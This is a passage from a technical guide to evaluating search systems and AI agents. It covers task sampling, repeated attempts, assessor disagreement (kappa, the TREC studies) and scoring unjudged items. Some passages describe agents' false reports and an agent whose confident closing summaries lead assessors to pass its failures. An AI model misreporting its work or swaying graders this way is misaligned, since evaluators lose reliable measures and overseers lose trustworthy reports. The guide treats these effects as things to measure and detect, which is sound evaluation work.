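The track's tasks were not a random sample of the logs either. In 2008, assessors looked through about 24 requests for each one they chose, apparently to find requests they felt comfortable judging.

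### Why tasks dominate the error

Scores vary from task to task for two reasons. Some tasks are harder for every system, which changes the scores but not the ranking. The difficulty of a task can also differ between systems, which can change the ranking. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of random noise in search experiments.

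For an agent, suppose an evaluator draws T tasks at random and judges r independent attempts at each. Let σ_b be the standard deviation between tasks in the agent's chance of success, and σ_w the typical standard deviation between attempts at the same task. The variance of the estimated success rate is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Tr}$$

More attempts at the same tasks reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

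An agent might succeed 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its overall success rate is then 50%, σ_b is 0.4, and σ_w is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. With 200 judgments, the evaluator could use any of the allocations in the first three rows below.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.060 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 0.057 |

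Repeating 50 tasks, however many times, cannot give as precise an estimate as attempting 200 different tasks once each. With four attempts per task, the evaluator would need about 146 tasks, or 584 judgments, to get a standard error of 0.035.

The formula applies when tasks are drawn from a much larger population. If the claim covers only a fixed list of 500 tasks, the first term is multiplied by about 1 − T/500, and it disappears once the evaluator has judged every task on the list.

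Judging more than one attempt per task can be worthwhile when tasks take a lot of work to prepare. If an expert has to study a codebase before judging any attempt at a task, judging a second attempt adds relatively little work. With the standard deviations above, two attempts per task are better than one when preparing a task takes more than about 3.6 times as much work as judging an attempt.

When comparing agents, the evaluator should give them the same tasks. If two agents have the success rates in the example and find the same tasks hard, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 0.050 with separate samples of 200 tasks. Using the same 200 tasks for both reduces it to 0.030, because task difficulty cancels out. The reduction will be smaller for real agents, since they won't find exactly the same tasks hard.

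### When repeated attempts are necessary

An average success rate can hide how consistent an agent is. The agent above and an agent with a 50% chance on every task both succeed on half their attempts, so one attempt per task can't distinguish them. With four attempts per task, the first succeeds every time on 33% of tasks and the second on only 6%.

The same goes for misbehaviour. A false-report rate of 1% could mean that every task carries a 1% risk, or that five tasks out of 500 provoke a false report every time. Developers could easily reproduce and study the second kind of failure, but they would have to repeat tasks to find out which kind they had.

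The evaluator can also estimate the variances in the formula by running a random subset of tasks twice. The estimate of σ_w² is half the share of these tasks whose two outcomes disagree. In the example, 18% would disagree, giving 0.09. Subtracting this from p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate, gives σ_b² = 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The agent must try the task again, because having a second expert read the same transcript would measure disagreement between experts instead.

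Search engines usually return the same results every time, so their evaluators have to create repeats. In *Using Replicates in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Voorhees, Samarov and Soboroff split the document collection at random and tested each system on every part. This let them separate a system's strength on particular tasks from its overall quality, which is impossible with a single test per task.

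### How large a difference has to be

Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, used past TREC results to estimate how often another set of tasks would reverse a comparison. The method works as follows:

1. Draw two sets of tasks of the same size, with no task in common.
2. For each pair of systems, record the difference in average score on the first set and check whether the second set reverses their order.
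3. Group the comparisons by the size of the difference and calculate the share of reversals in each group.
4. Repeat with many random draws and with sets of different sizes.

For 95% confidence, the difference between two systems' scores on one set of tasks must be large enough that a second set reverses it no more than 5% of the time. Fifty tasks can be split into two separate sets of at most 25, so Voorhees and Buckley measured error rates for sets of up to 25 tasks and extrapolated to larger ones. The rates were higher than they had expected.

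Buckley and Voorhees later applied the procedure to three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | MAP difference needed | Share of the best run's MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 (1999) | 50 | 0.040 | 9.7% |
| TREC-10 (2001) | 50 | 0.047 | 16.6% |
| TREC-12 (2003) | 100 | 0.024 | 7.7% |

The first and third collections use the same documents. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, doubling the tasks should reduce 0.040 to about 0.028, which is fairly close to the reported 0.024. The two collections with 50 tasks needed different margins, so the number of tasks alone doesn't determine the margin. It also depends on the measure, and precision in the top ten needed a margin of 0.093 on TREC-8.

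Four agents form only six pairs, too few for reliable reversal rates. An evaluator can instead use the calculation in Sakai (2015), in *Topic set size design*. Let D be the smallest difference worth detecting, divided by the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the two systems. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a test at the usual 5% level, the number of tasks is approximately

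$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{D}\right)^2 + 1.9$$

Detecting a medium effect (D = 0.5) takes 34 tasks after a small correction, and detecting a small one (D = 0.2) takes about 200. This helps explain why published advice on the number of tasks varies so much. *A few good topics* cites recommendations ranging from at least 25 tasks (preferably 50) to 150, along with advice from 1976 that 1,000 are sometimes needed.

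With the success rates assumed above, experts in the running example who read the same 50 tasks for every agent have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 percentage points between two agents. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability would take about 570 tasks, more than the 500 available. The detectable difference and the number of tasks needed would both be larger if the agents differed in which tasks they found hard.

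### Tasks that share a source

These calculations treat tasks as independent, but many benchmarks take several tasks from one codebase, website or document. An agent that misunderstands the codebase may fail them all. If each source supplies m tasks, and outcomes on two tasks from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent tasks by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

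Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of tasks when each source supplies many of them. With ten tasks per source and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 500 tasks from 50 sources are as informative as about 263 independent tasks. If the 500 tasks came from ten sources, 50 from each, the factor would be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 and the effective number about 85.

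The same formula applies to repeated attempts, with the task as the source. In the earlier example, the correlation between two attempts at one task is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Four attempts at each task multiply the variance by 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.92, which raises the standard error from 0.035 to 0.060, as in the table.

Taking fewer tasks from each of more sources reduces the problem. If there are enough sources, the evaluator can also calculate an average for each one and base the standard error on how much those averages vary. This applies when the sources are a sample from a larger population, such as all the codebases users might bring. It is unnecessary if the claim covers only the sources in the benchmark and the evaluator samples from every one.

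### Judging part of a benchmark

In *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) asked how much of an agent benchmark an evaluator must run to decide whether one agent beats another by a chosen margin. They took completed public results, hid some of the tasks and applied a decision rule to the rest. The rule first checks that the visible tasks include enough from each group, such as each code repository. It then resamples those tasks many times and makes a decision only if at most 5% of the resamples support the opposite conclusion. Otherwise the comparison remains unresolved.

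A share of the tasks counted as sufficient if wrong decisions and decisions made without enough tasks from each group were both at 5% or less, and no more than 25% of comparisons were unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | Lead of over 5 points | Lead of over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 359 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
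| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (repairing software) | 300 | Over 95% | 55% | 35% |

No single share of tasks is enough for every benchmark. The companion analysis *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) attributes this largely to unresolved comparisons. On SWE-bench Lite, using a quarter of the tasks kept wrong decisions rare but left 56% of comparisons unresolved. An evaluator who reported only the accuracy of the decisions made would miss the unresolved comparisons.

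Running the cheapest tasks first saved money but led to poor decisions. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks made up about 12% of the tested agent's total cost, but never included enough tasks from every group. When the decision rule was applied to them anyway, it missed four of the five cases in which an agent really led by more than 5 points.

The figures for SWE-bench are high partly because the rule's resampling is poorly suited to predicting the result on the full benchmark. Once the evaluator has seen 285 of 300 tasks, the remaining 15 can change the final difference by at most 5 points. The resampling nevertheless treats the 285 as a sample from an unlimited supply, which overstates the uncertainty about the final result more than fourfold. That caution is appropriate for a claim about new tasks of the same kind, but excessive for predicting the completed benchmark.

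Huang and Shen averaged any repeated attempts before making comparisons, so their results leave out variation between attempts. They also left to future work a full treatment of tasks and systems that are related to one another. Their rule applies to a single decision at a budget fixed beforehand, so an evaluator who keeps checking and stops when the result looks clear needs a different test.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) deal with variation between attempts directly in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*. They estimate the average outcome over a fixed grid of tasks and planned attempts. In the main experiment, the grid had 880 programming tasks with five recorded attempts each, or 4,400 outcomes, and the budget covered 1,100 of them. They took one random attempt at every task and a second at 220 random tasks. If the two attempts at a task seldom disagreed, the unseen attempts probably resembled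 the seen ones, which justified a narrower confidence interval.

For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower 95% intervals than drawing 1,100 outcomes at random from the whole grid, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The repeats are consistent with the advice to prefer new tasks, because the design already includes every task. When Cheng and colleagues skipped some tasks and repeated the others more often, the intervals were about 30% wider than with simple random sampling.

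The intervals are valid for any pattern of outcomes if the evaluator chooses the attempts at random beforehand, but they apply only to the fixed grid and may be wide. On agent records where each outcome combined up to two attempts, such as whether both succeeded, the method beat simple random sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions. Covering every task in the running example would take 500 expert readings per agent, ten times the budget, so the design is more practical when a script can score the outcomes.

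## When assessors disagree

The calculations so far treat every label as fact, but another assessor might have chosen a different one. Such disagreement ended the first recorded test of search methods, in the early 1950s. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes how two groups with competing indexing systems searched 15,000 documents for 98 requests and then judged the results separately. Even after each group had reconsidered the other's choices, their rate of agreement was only 30.9%. Later evaluators mostly let one person judge each task, which avoided these disputes but left open whether a different judge would have changed the results.

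### Overlap and kappa

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) estimates how two assessors would label the whole pool from the fourth TREC. The first assessor wrote the task, and the second was new to it.

| | Second: relevant | Second: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: relevant** | 4.2% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| **First: not relevant** | 4.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| **Total** | 9.0% | 91.0% | 100% |

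The two agree on 91.2% of the documents, mostly because so few documents are relevant. Overlap ignores the documents that both reject. It divides the number that both call relevant by the number that at least one does:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{4.2}{4.2 + 4.0 + 4.8} = 0.32$$

Cohen's kappa keeps all four cells but subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from two people who label at random at their own usual rates, then

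$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_e is 0.082 × 0.090 + 0.918 × 0.910 = 0.843, so kappa is (0.912 − 0.843)/(1 − 0.843) = 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Raw agreement is almost useless for rare misbehaviour. If two experts each flag 1% of transcripts but never flag the same one, they agree on 98% of all transcripts, even though their overlap is 0 and their kappa is slightly below 0.

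### Voorhees's experiment

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether such disagreement changes the ranking of systems. The main experiment used the fourth TREC (TREC-4) and went as follows:

1. Take the labels of the person who wrote each task. Ask two more assessors to judge up to 200 of the documents that this person marked relevant and up to 200 of the others. According to NIST's *Experiment 1*, 14 people took part.
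2. For each of 48 tasks, pick one of the three assessors at random and use that person's labels. The result is a complete label set that TREC could have ended up with if it had assigned the work differently.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times. There are 3^48 possible sets, so this is a tiny but random sample of them.
4. Score 33 systems on each set by mean average precision, rank them, and compare the rankings.

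The second assessor's overlap with the first was 0.42, and the third's was 0.49. Yet NIST's *Consistency* reports a mean tau of 0.938 between rankings, so only about 16 of the 528 pairs of systems changed order. Results were similar for other measures, other types of assessor, and labels that reflected a group's opinion instead of one person's.

The design makes the rankings look somewhat more stable than they would be with entirely new assessors, because two random label sets use the same person's labels on a third of the tasks, on average, and documents that nobody rejudged kept their original labels in every evaluation. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Assessors at the University of Waterloo had labelled more than 13,000 documents for the sixth TREC while preparing their own entry, and their overlap with NIST's assessors was 0.33. Saracevic reports that the ranking of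 74 systems was again stable and that any pair had a fairly low probability of changing places.

Quoted overlap figures are hard to compare or use as benchmarks without knowing the collection, the documents included and the number of people compared. Voorhees calculated 0.42 and 0.49 on the re-judged sample, which included about 91% of the documents first marked relevant but only 14% of the others. The sample therefore left out most of the documents that only a later assessor would have accepted. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* corrects for this and estimates 0.30 and 0.35 for the whole pool. The overlap among all three assessors on the sample was 0.30. A more recent table of earlier studies lists an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890 for Voorhees's work without naming the collection.

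TREC's 1999 question-answering track provides evidence closer to open-ended output, because its assessors judged short pieces of text that systems had extracted. Voorhees and Tice expected users to disagree about such answers much as the assessors had. Three people judged the answers to each of 198 questions, and NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* describes about 100,000 label sets made by the same random mixing. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings from different one-judge sets, and 0.956 between those rankings and the ranking from labels in which the judges' disagreements had been resolved. Resolving every disagreement therefore gained very little when the goal was to rank systems. However, these answers were at most 250 characters long and offered far less to disagree about than an agent's transcript does.

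### Judging a modern collection again

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on the passage collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. The collection's 43 tasks are search queries with no description of what the searcher wanted, and its original assessors chose among four grades of relevance. Eight retrieval researchers made the new judgments, with two assigned to each task. They judged every passage that had originally received at least the second-lowest grade, and a sample of those marked not relevant.

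The overlap was only 0.15 when assessors had to choose the same grade out of four. When the grades were reduced to relevant and not relevant, it was between 0.45 and 0.48, close to what Voorhees had found, so the finer scale accounts for much of the apparent decline. The two new assessors also agreed with each other far more than with the original labels, which suggests that labels depend on the conditions under which people judge as well as on their opinions.

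Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous queries. "Dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to a phrase or a film. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined someone worried about a sibling, while the other imagined a reader who knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between them. Agreement on that task was close to chance. Parry and colleagues later gave assessors fixed descriptions for three queries, and agreement was still much lower on the hardest query than on the other two.

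Rankings from 10,000 mixed label sets had a mean tau of 0.897 with the official ranking. Using only the new assessors' labels lowered it to 0.879. The overall order was therefore fairly stable, but systems that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results fell significantly under the new labels. Their ranks were more stable when a neural search model supplied the initial results. Parry and colleagues think the most likely cause is that these systems are sensitive to the order in which they receive passages, so the fall isn't clear evidence that they had been fitted to the original assessors' preferences. It does show that an individual system's rank can change a lot even when the average tau is high.

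### When a collection expires

A test collection expires when a higher score on it no longer means a better system, which can happen even if the collection hasn't changed. Researchers keep the models that score well on a popular collection, train new models to imitate them, and test the new models on the same labels. Over time, the models may learn the original assessors' interpretation of the queries as well as how to search.

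To estimate where this point lies, Parry and colleagues ranked each task's passages by the new assessors' grades and scored the rankings against the original labels, as they would for a search system. Averaging the two assessors' grades gave an nDCG of 0.81 over the top ten, while using the lower grade gave 0.76. The best published systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would agree with the original assessors more closely than other careful readers do, and its advantage might only be a better match to the original assessors' taste.

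The limit is approximate, because the 0.81 has a margin of about 0.05 either way. It also applies only to that measure. The top 100 results from the strong neural systems included about 67% of the relevant passages, while those from the human rankings included 86%, so the same collection could still show improvements in recall.

Fixed nugget lists and scoring guides for open-ended answers can expire in the same way if developers tune their models against them for long enough. The equivalent check is to have an expert who has never seen the nugget list write an answer, and to score that answer against the list. If the expert and the best models both score 70%, a model that later reaches 80% may only have learned which facts the list's writer likes to include.

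### Why the ranking survives

*26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2013), a set of class notes, quotes Voorhees's explanation. The scores are averages over many tasks. People disagree mainly about borderline documents, which systems tend to rank below the documents everyone accepts. Precision and recall depend on the relative positions of relevant and non-relevant documents, so changing some labels may barely affect the order.

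Averaging can offset large disagreements between assessors. On one TREC-4 task, the first of three assessors marked 133 documents relevant. Another rejected 78 of these, and the third rejected all 133 but accepted a document that the first had not.

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* shows by simulation that label errors can greatly distort systems' scores while largely preserving their ranking. One simulation randomly flipped some of the first assessor's labels, at the rates at which the second assessor had disagreed. The simulated scores were at most half of those from the second assessor's actual labels, but the two rankings still had a mean tau of about 0.92. In another simulation, the chance of a flip depended on how highly the systems had ranked the document. The scores were much more accurate, with a typical error of 0.015 instead of 0.114, but tau fell to 0.87. These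 flips favoured systems that returned the same documents as most others, so they did more harm to the ranking even though the errors in the scores were smaller.

The same reasoning can be written as a formula for an agent's success rate. Let θ be the true rate, s the chance that an assessor passes a successful transcript, and f the chance that the assessor passes a failed one. The expected measured rate is

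$$s\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (s - f)\theta$$

If s and f are the same for agents A and B, the difference between their measured rates is

$$(s - f)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

As long as s is larger than f, the better agent stays ahead on average, but its lead shrinks. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, true rates of 60% and 50% become 58% and 50%. Detecting an 8-point gap takes about 1.6 times as many transcripts as detecting a 10-point gap.

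### Whether this holds for transcripts

The formula requires assessors to treat every agent alike. Search evaluation nearly meets this requirement because systems retrieve documents that somebody else wrote, and a wrong label affects every system that returned the document. But an agent writes much of what the assessor reads, so its style can influence the verdict.

Suppose agent A truly succeeds on 50% of tasks and agent B on 45%. Assessors pass 95% of the real successes for both. They also pass 10% of A's failures, but 25% of B's, because B ends its work with a long, confident summary. The measured rates are 52.5% for A and 56.5% for B. If such summaries sway every expert equally, a second expert will also wrongly rank B above A, and kappa may be high. Rescoring under different assessors reveals only the biases that they don't share. To find a shared bias, the evaluator needs evidence that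 the agent's prose can't affect, such as the repaired program's running time, or an expert's judgments of some final states with the summaries removed.

An assessor's strictness must also affect every system equally. At TREC, one person usually judges all the documents for a task, so a strict assessor is strict with every system. An evaluator of agents can do the same by giving one expert all four transcripts for a task, in random order and without the agents' names. If one expert read agents A and B while another read C and D, a difference in the experts' strictness would look like a difference in the agents' performance.

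Averaging evens out disagreements between assessors only if there are enough tasks. Saracevic cites a study by Wallis and Thom with seven queries, in which the better of two search methods depended on which set of labels was used, though the methods' scores were close. In a study by Burgin with 100 queries, four sets of labels gave no noticeable differences in average performance but many for individual queries. Scores are also sensitive to small changes when a task has very few relevant documents. If a task has only one, moving it from rank 1 to rank 2 halves the task's average precision. Voorhees left out tasks with fewer than five relevant documents in the second experiment. Evaluations of rare misbehaviour have the same problem because they contain so few cases. If one expert finds five cases in an agent's 500 transcripts and a second expert rejects two of them, the agent's rate falls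 from 1% to 0.6%.

Changing the standard can also change the ranking. Saracevic describes a later study by Voorhees in which the systems best at finding highly relevant web pages were not the best at finding relevant pages in general. Likewise, the agent that most often does excellent work may not be the one that most often does acceptable work. More careful labelling won't remove that difference, because the two standards measure different things.

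### Errors in an absolute rate

Averaging over more tasks does not correct a measured rate, because f and s remain in the formula. In the TREC-4 pool, the first assessor called 8.2% of the documents relevant. One of the other two assessors judged a sample, which suggests that person would have called 12.6% of the same pool relevant.

Assessors' errors distort the estimated rate most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of transcripts contain a false report. An expert who catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the honest transcripts will report a rate of 0.8% + 1.98%, or about 2.8%. About seven in ten flags are wrong, and an agent that never lied would still appear to lie in 2% of transcripts. Having a second expert check each flagged transcript removes many of the false alarms and takes little work, since few transcripts are flagged, but it doesn't find the false reports that the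 first expert missed.

Lawyers face this problem when they search a company's files for documents to hand over in a lawsuit, because the court may want to know what share of the relevant documents they found. TREC simulated this task in its Legal Track. Participants could appeal an assessor's label to a "topic authority", who had the final say on what counted as relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports that corrections made on appeal greatly changed systems' scores relative to one another, so even rankings were less secure here. It suggests that the effect may be greater when people do much of the searching, as they did in this track.

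Grossman and Cormack examined the appealed labels and concluded that most of the errors were plain failures to follow the written guidelines. But participants appealed only when they thought an error was beyond argument, so the appeals say little about how common honest disagreement was. Webber and colleagues had a better way to estimate error rates, in which the authority checks a random sample of the labels. This requires someone whose judgment defines the right answer, such as a lawyer running a case or whoever wrote a rule about what an agent must report. When two equally qualified experts disagree about whether a repair is good enough, there is no such authority.

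### Judging some tasks twice

An evaluator can find out how much the results depend on the assessor by having two people judge a random subset. With 200 expert readings for the running example, the procedure might be:

1. **Divide the readings.** Draw 38 of the 500 tasks at random. One expert reads all four agents' transcripts for each, which takes 152 readings. A second expert independently reads all four for a random 10 of these tasks, which takes 40. The remaining eight go on giving the first expert eight transcripts a second time, well after the first reading and without saying so.

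2. **Rescore the agents under each expert's labels.** The table shows invented results for the 10 tasks that both experts judged.

| Agent | First expert | Second expert | Range over mixed label sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 50–70% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 30–60% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 50–70% |
| D | 30% | 20% | 20–30% |

3. **Mix the labels by task.** Choosing one expert for each of the 10 tasks gives 2^10 = 1,024 label sets, few enough for a program to try them all. All four agents' labels for a task should come from the same expert. The last column gives each agent's lowest and highest score over these sets.

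4. **Report the spread and the rank changes.** Agents A and C change places when the expert changes, so the labels can't settle which is better. Agent D never overtakes another agent, though it can tie with B. The average success rate is 52.5% with the first expert and 42.5% with the second. The uncertainty from having only 10 tasks comes on top of all this, so the evaluator should use the table to see how much the expert matters and the full 38 tasks to estimate the rates.

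5. **Report agreement with the counts behind it.** Suppose both experts pass 15 of the 40 transcripts, only the first passes six, only the second passes two, and both fail 17. Overlap is 15/23 = 0.65 and kappa is 0.60. Neither figure reveals that the first expert is more lenient, but the six and the two do.

6. **Find the cause of each disagreement.** Before the experts discuss the eight disputed transcripts, each writes down the reason for the label and the passage it rests on. If an expert overlooked a passage and changes the label on seeing it, the cause was a slip. If they agree about what the agent did but read the rule differently, the instructions were unclear. If they agree about both the facts and the rule and still reach different verdicts, the difference of view is real.

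The hidden repeats in step 1 help with the first of these causes. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, looked for near-identical documents that TREC's assessors had judged twice for the same task without being asked to. Among pairs with at least one relevant label, 15% to 19% had inconsistent labels on a yes-or-no scale, and up to 24% did on a three-grade scale. Some apparent disagreement between two people is therefore one person's inconsistency. In three of the five groups of collections, inconsistent pairs were significantly further apart in the reading order than consistent ones. At the sixth TREC, inconsistent pairs were separated by an average of 133 documents and consistent pairs by 32. Experts' standards may drift over a long job, which is another reason to shuffle the agents' transcripts and to read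 all four for a task close together.

When the instructions are at fault, the evaluator should rewrite the rule, apply it to every transcript it affects, and test it on tasks the experts haven't discussed. The rule might say whether a repair still counts as a success if the agent also rewrote unrelated files. Longer instructions don't always help. Scholer and colleagues found only slightly fewer inconsistencies on TREC's first 100 tasks, whose descriptions were two to three times as long as those of later tasks. In a study of legal review, Webber and colleagues found that more detailed instructions did not reduce errors.

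The results should show real differences of view between assessors. If one expert fails any repair that makes the code harder to maintain and the other cares only that the program runs fast, a compromise label would represent neither expert's standard. The evaluator can report both success rates and explain the standard behind each, so a team that must maintain the code for years can use the rate that accounts for maintainability.

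## Scoring with unjudged items

Having a second expert label some items shows how much a score depends on who did the labelling. But most items have no label, and every score also depends on some assumption about those items, which can determine which system looks best.

### Four treatments of one ranking

Suppose a run returns eight documents in this order: relevant, unjudged, not relevant, relevant, unjudged, relevant, not relevant, unjudged. The assessors also know of a fourth relevant document, which the run did not return.

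Evaluators usually count the unjudged documents as not relevant. This is the default in trec_eval, TREC's scoring program, according to *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, by Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues. With this rule, the precisions at the three relevant documents are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/6, and average precision is (1 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0)/4 = 0.50.

An evaluator can instead delete the unjudged documents and move the remaining ones up, which produces a condensed list. In this example, the list becomes relevant, not relevant, relevant, relevant, not relevant. The precisions at the relevant documents become 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and average precision rises to 0.60.

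Bpref, short for "binary preference", also uses only the judged documents. Buckley and Voorhees designed it to depend on how often a run places documents known to be bad above documents known to be good:

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1 - \frac{n_r}{R}\right)$$

R is the number of known relevant documents, and the sum covers those that the run returned. For each one, n_r is the number of judged non-relevant documents above it, capped at R. In the example, the top relevant document has none above it and the other two have one each, so bpref is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.625. Unjudged documents have no effect, wherever they appear. When R is large, bpref also gives only a small penalty for a mistake at the top of the list. If a run returns one judged non-relevant document followed by 100 relevant ones, and no other relevant documents are known, bpref is 0.99 while average precision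 is 0.96.

Rank-biased precision leaves the gaps open. It is based on an imaginary reader who looks at the first document and then moves on to each further one with a fixed probability p, the persistence. The document at rank k has the weight (1 − p)p^(k−1), and the weights of an endless ranking add up to 1. Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, give the result as a range:

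$$\text{lower} = \sum_{\text{relevant}} (1-p)\,p^{k-1}, \qquad \text{upper} = 1 - \sum_{\text{not relevant}} (1-p)\,p^{k-1}$$

The difference between the lower and upper scores is the residual, the total weight of every document whose relevance is unknown. With a persistence of 0.8, the lower score is 0.200 + 0.102 + 0.066 = 0.37 and the upper score is 1 − (0.128 + 0.052) = 0.82, so the residual is 0.45. The three unjudged documents account for 0.28 of it, and the documents after rank 8 account for the other 0.17.

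The table shows what would happen if an assessor now read the three unjudged documents.

| Treatment | Score now | If all three are not relevant | If all three are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, unjudged counted as not relevant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average precision, condensed list | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Bpref | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Rank-biased precision | 0.37–0.82 | 0.37–0.54 | 0.65–0.82 |

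Only rank-biased precision indicated how far the score could move. But its single scores are not comparable with those of the other measures, because it does not account for relevant documents that the run missed. Even a run that ranked four relevant documents first and no others after them would score only 0.59.

### Ranking systems with a fraction of the labels

To test bpref, Buckley and Voorhees removed judgments from three TREC collections and checked whether the ranking of systems stayed the same. For each task, they shuffled the relevant documents and the judged non-relevant documents separately. They kept the first 90% of both lists, then the first 80%, and so on down to 1%, always leaving at least one relevant and ten non-relevant documents. Including the full judgments, this made 17 nested label sets. They scored between 73 and 124 runs per collection on every set and compared each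 ranking with the same measure's ranking on the full judgments.

The experiment used a variant called bpref-10, which replaces R with R + 10 inside the brackets and in the limit on n_r. Plain bpref is too coarse when a task has only one or two relevant documents left. (On the eight-document ranking, the variant gives 0.71.)

Tau for bpref-10 stayed above 0.9 until only 25% of the labels remained on TREC-8, and until 50% remained on TREC-10, the noisiest of the three collections. The rankings by mean average precision (MAP) deteriorated sooner. MAP scores also fell steadily, because every relevant document that lost its label counted as not relevant, whereas the average bpref-10 score drifted slowly upwards. On TREC-10, however, precision in the top ten had a slightly higher tau than bpref-10 once 40% or fewer of the labels were left. The results for the smallest sets are weak evidence about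 the effect of missing labels as such, because at 1%, between 78% and 92% of tasks had only one relevant document left, and any measure is unstable with so few.

Bpref is valid if, for a given system and rank, a document's chance of being in the judged pool does not depend on whether it is relevant. The experiment met this condition because Buckley and Voorhees deleted labels at random, but a real pool may not meet it. They pointed out that a good system of a new kind might retrieve documents for different reasons from the systems that built the pool, and so return more non-relevant documents that nobody had judged. Bpref would not penalise the system for returning those documents.

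Buckley and Voorhees had some evidence that the problem was small. Only 70 of the 124 runs on TREC-8 had contributed to the pool, yet bpref agreed closely with MAP across all 124. But MAP relied on the same pool, so this agreement does not rule out pool bias. They called for more investigation before anyone used bpref to judge systems that had not contributed to the pool.

### Why deleting items raises scores

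Fröbe and colleagues recount that condensed lists became popular because they are simple and gave better results than bpref in experiments. Condensed lists also tend to overrate systems, because deleting an unjudged document moves everything below it up. A run that returns nine unjudged documents and then a relevant one gets the same score as a run that puts the relevant one first.

This would do little harm if unjudged documents were relevant about as often as judged ones. In a leave-out test by Fröbe and colleagues on the TREC collection Robust04, only 4% of the documents whose labels were removed were relevant, compared with 20% of the pool.

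Both errors occurred in a test of three neural search models on TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the coronavirus. Researchers ran the models after the collection's pool was complete. Between 17% and 41% of the models' top-ten results had no label, and assessors later read them. The table gives nDCG over the top ten. For comparison, the best run in the first round of TREC-COVID, which had labels for all its results, scored 0.679.

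| Model | Unjudged | Counted as not relevant | Deleted | Bootstrap | After judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.633 | 0.555 |

Counting unjudged documents as not relevant ranked ANCE below the best TREC run, although ANCE was clearly better. When unjudged documents were deleted instead, TAS-B ranked above that run despite being far worse. Deletion caused the largest error for TAS-B, which had the most unjudged documents.

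### Drawing labels for the gaps

The bootstrap column comes from a method that Fröbe and colleagues proposed for nDCG. It draws plausible labels for the unjudged documents many times over and records how the score varies:

1. Estimate how likely each grade is. The version that worked best averages two sets of shares: how common each grade is in the whole pool, and how common it is among the judged documents that this run returned.
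2. For each unjudged document in the run's top ten, draw a grade with those probabilities.
3. Take that grade away from a judged document outside the run's top ten and give it to the unjudged one. If no document there has the grade, use the next lower grade available, or 0 if there is none.
4. Calculate nDCG, then repeat the whole process, usually 1,000 times.
5. Report the most common score as the estimate. A high percentile, such as the 95th, can serve as an upper limit.

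Step 3 keeps the number of documents of each grade fixed, so the score of the perfect ordering, which nDCG divides by, doesn't change. The result therefore stays comparable with other systems' scores.

On the eight-document ranking, suppose 20% of the pool is relevant. Of the run's five judged documents, 60% are relevant, so the average of the two rates is 40%. Only one relevant label is available, from the document that the run missed. If the program works down from the top, the label goes to rank 2 in 40% of draws, to rank 5 in 24%, to rank 8 in 14%, and to none of them in the remaining 22%. The corresponding nDCG scores, using the later variant of the formula, are 0.94, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.70. The method cannot label all three unjudged documents relevant, because it has only one label to assign. It may therefore still underrate a system that has found many relevant documents outside the pool.

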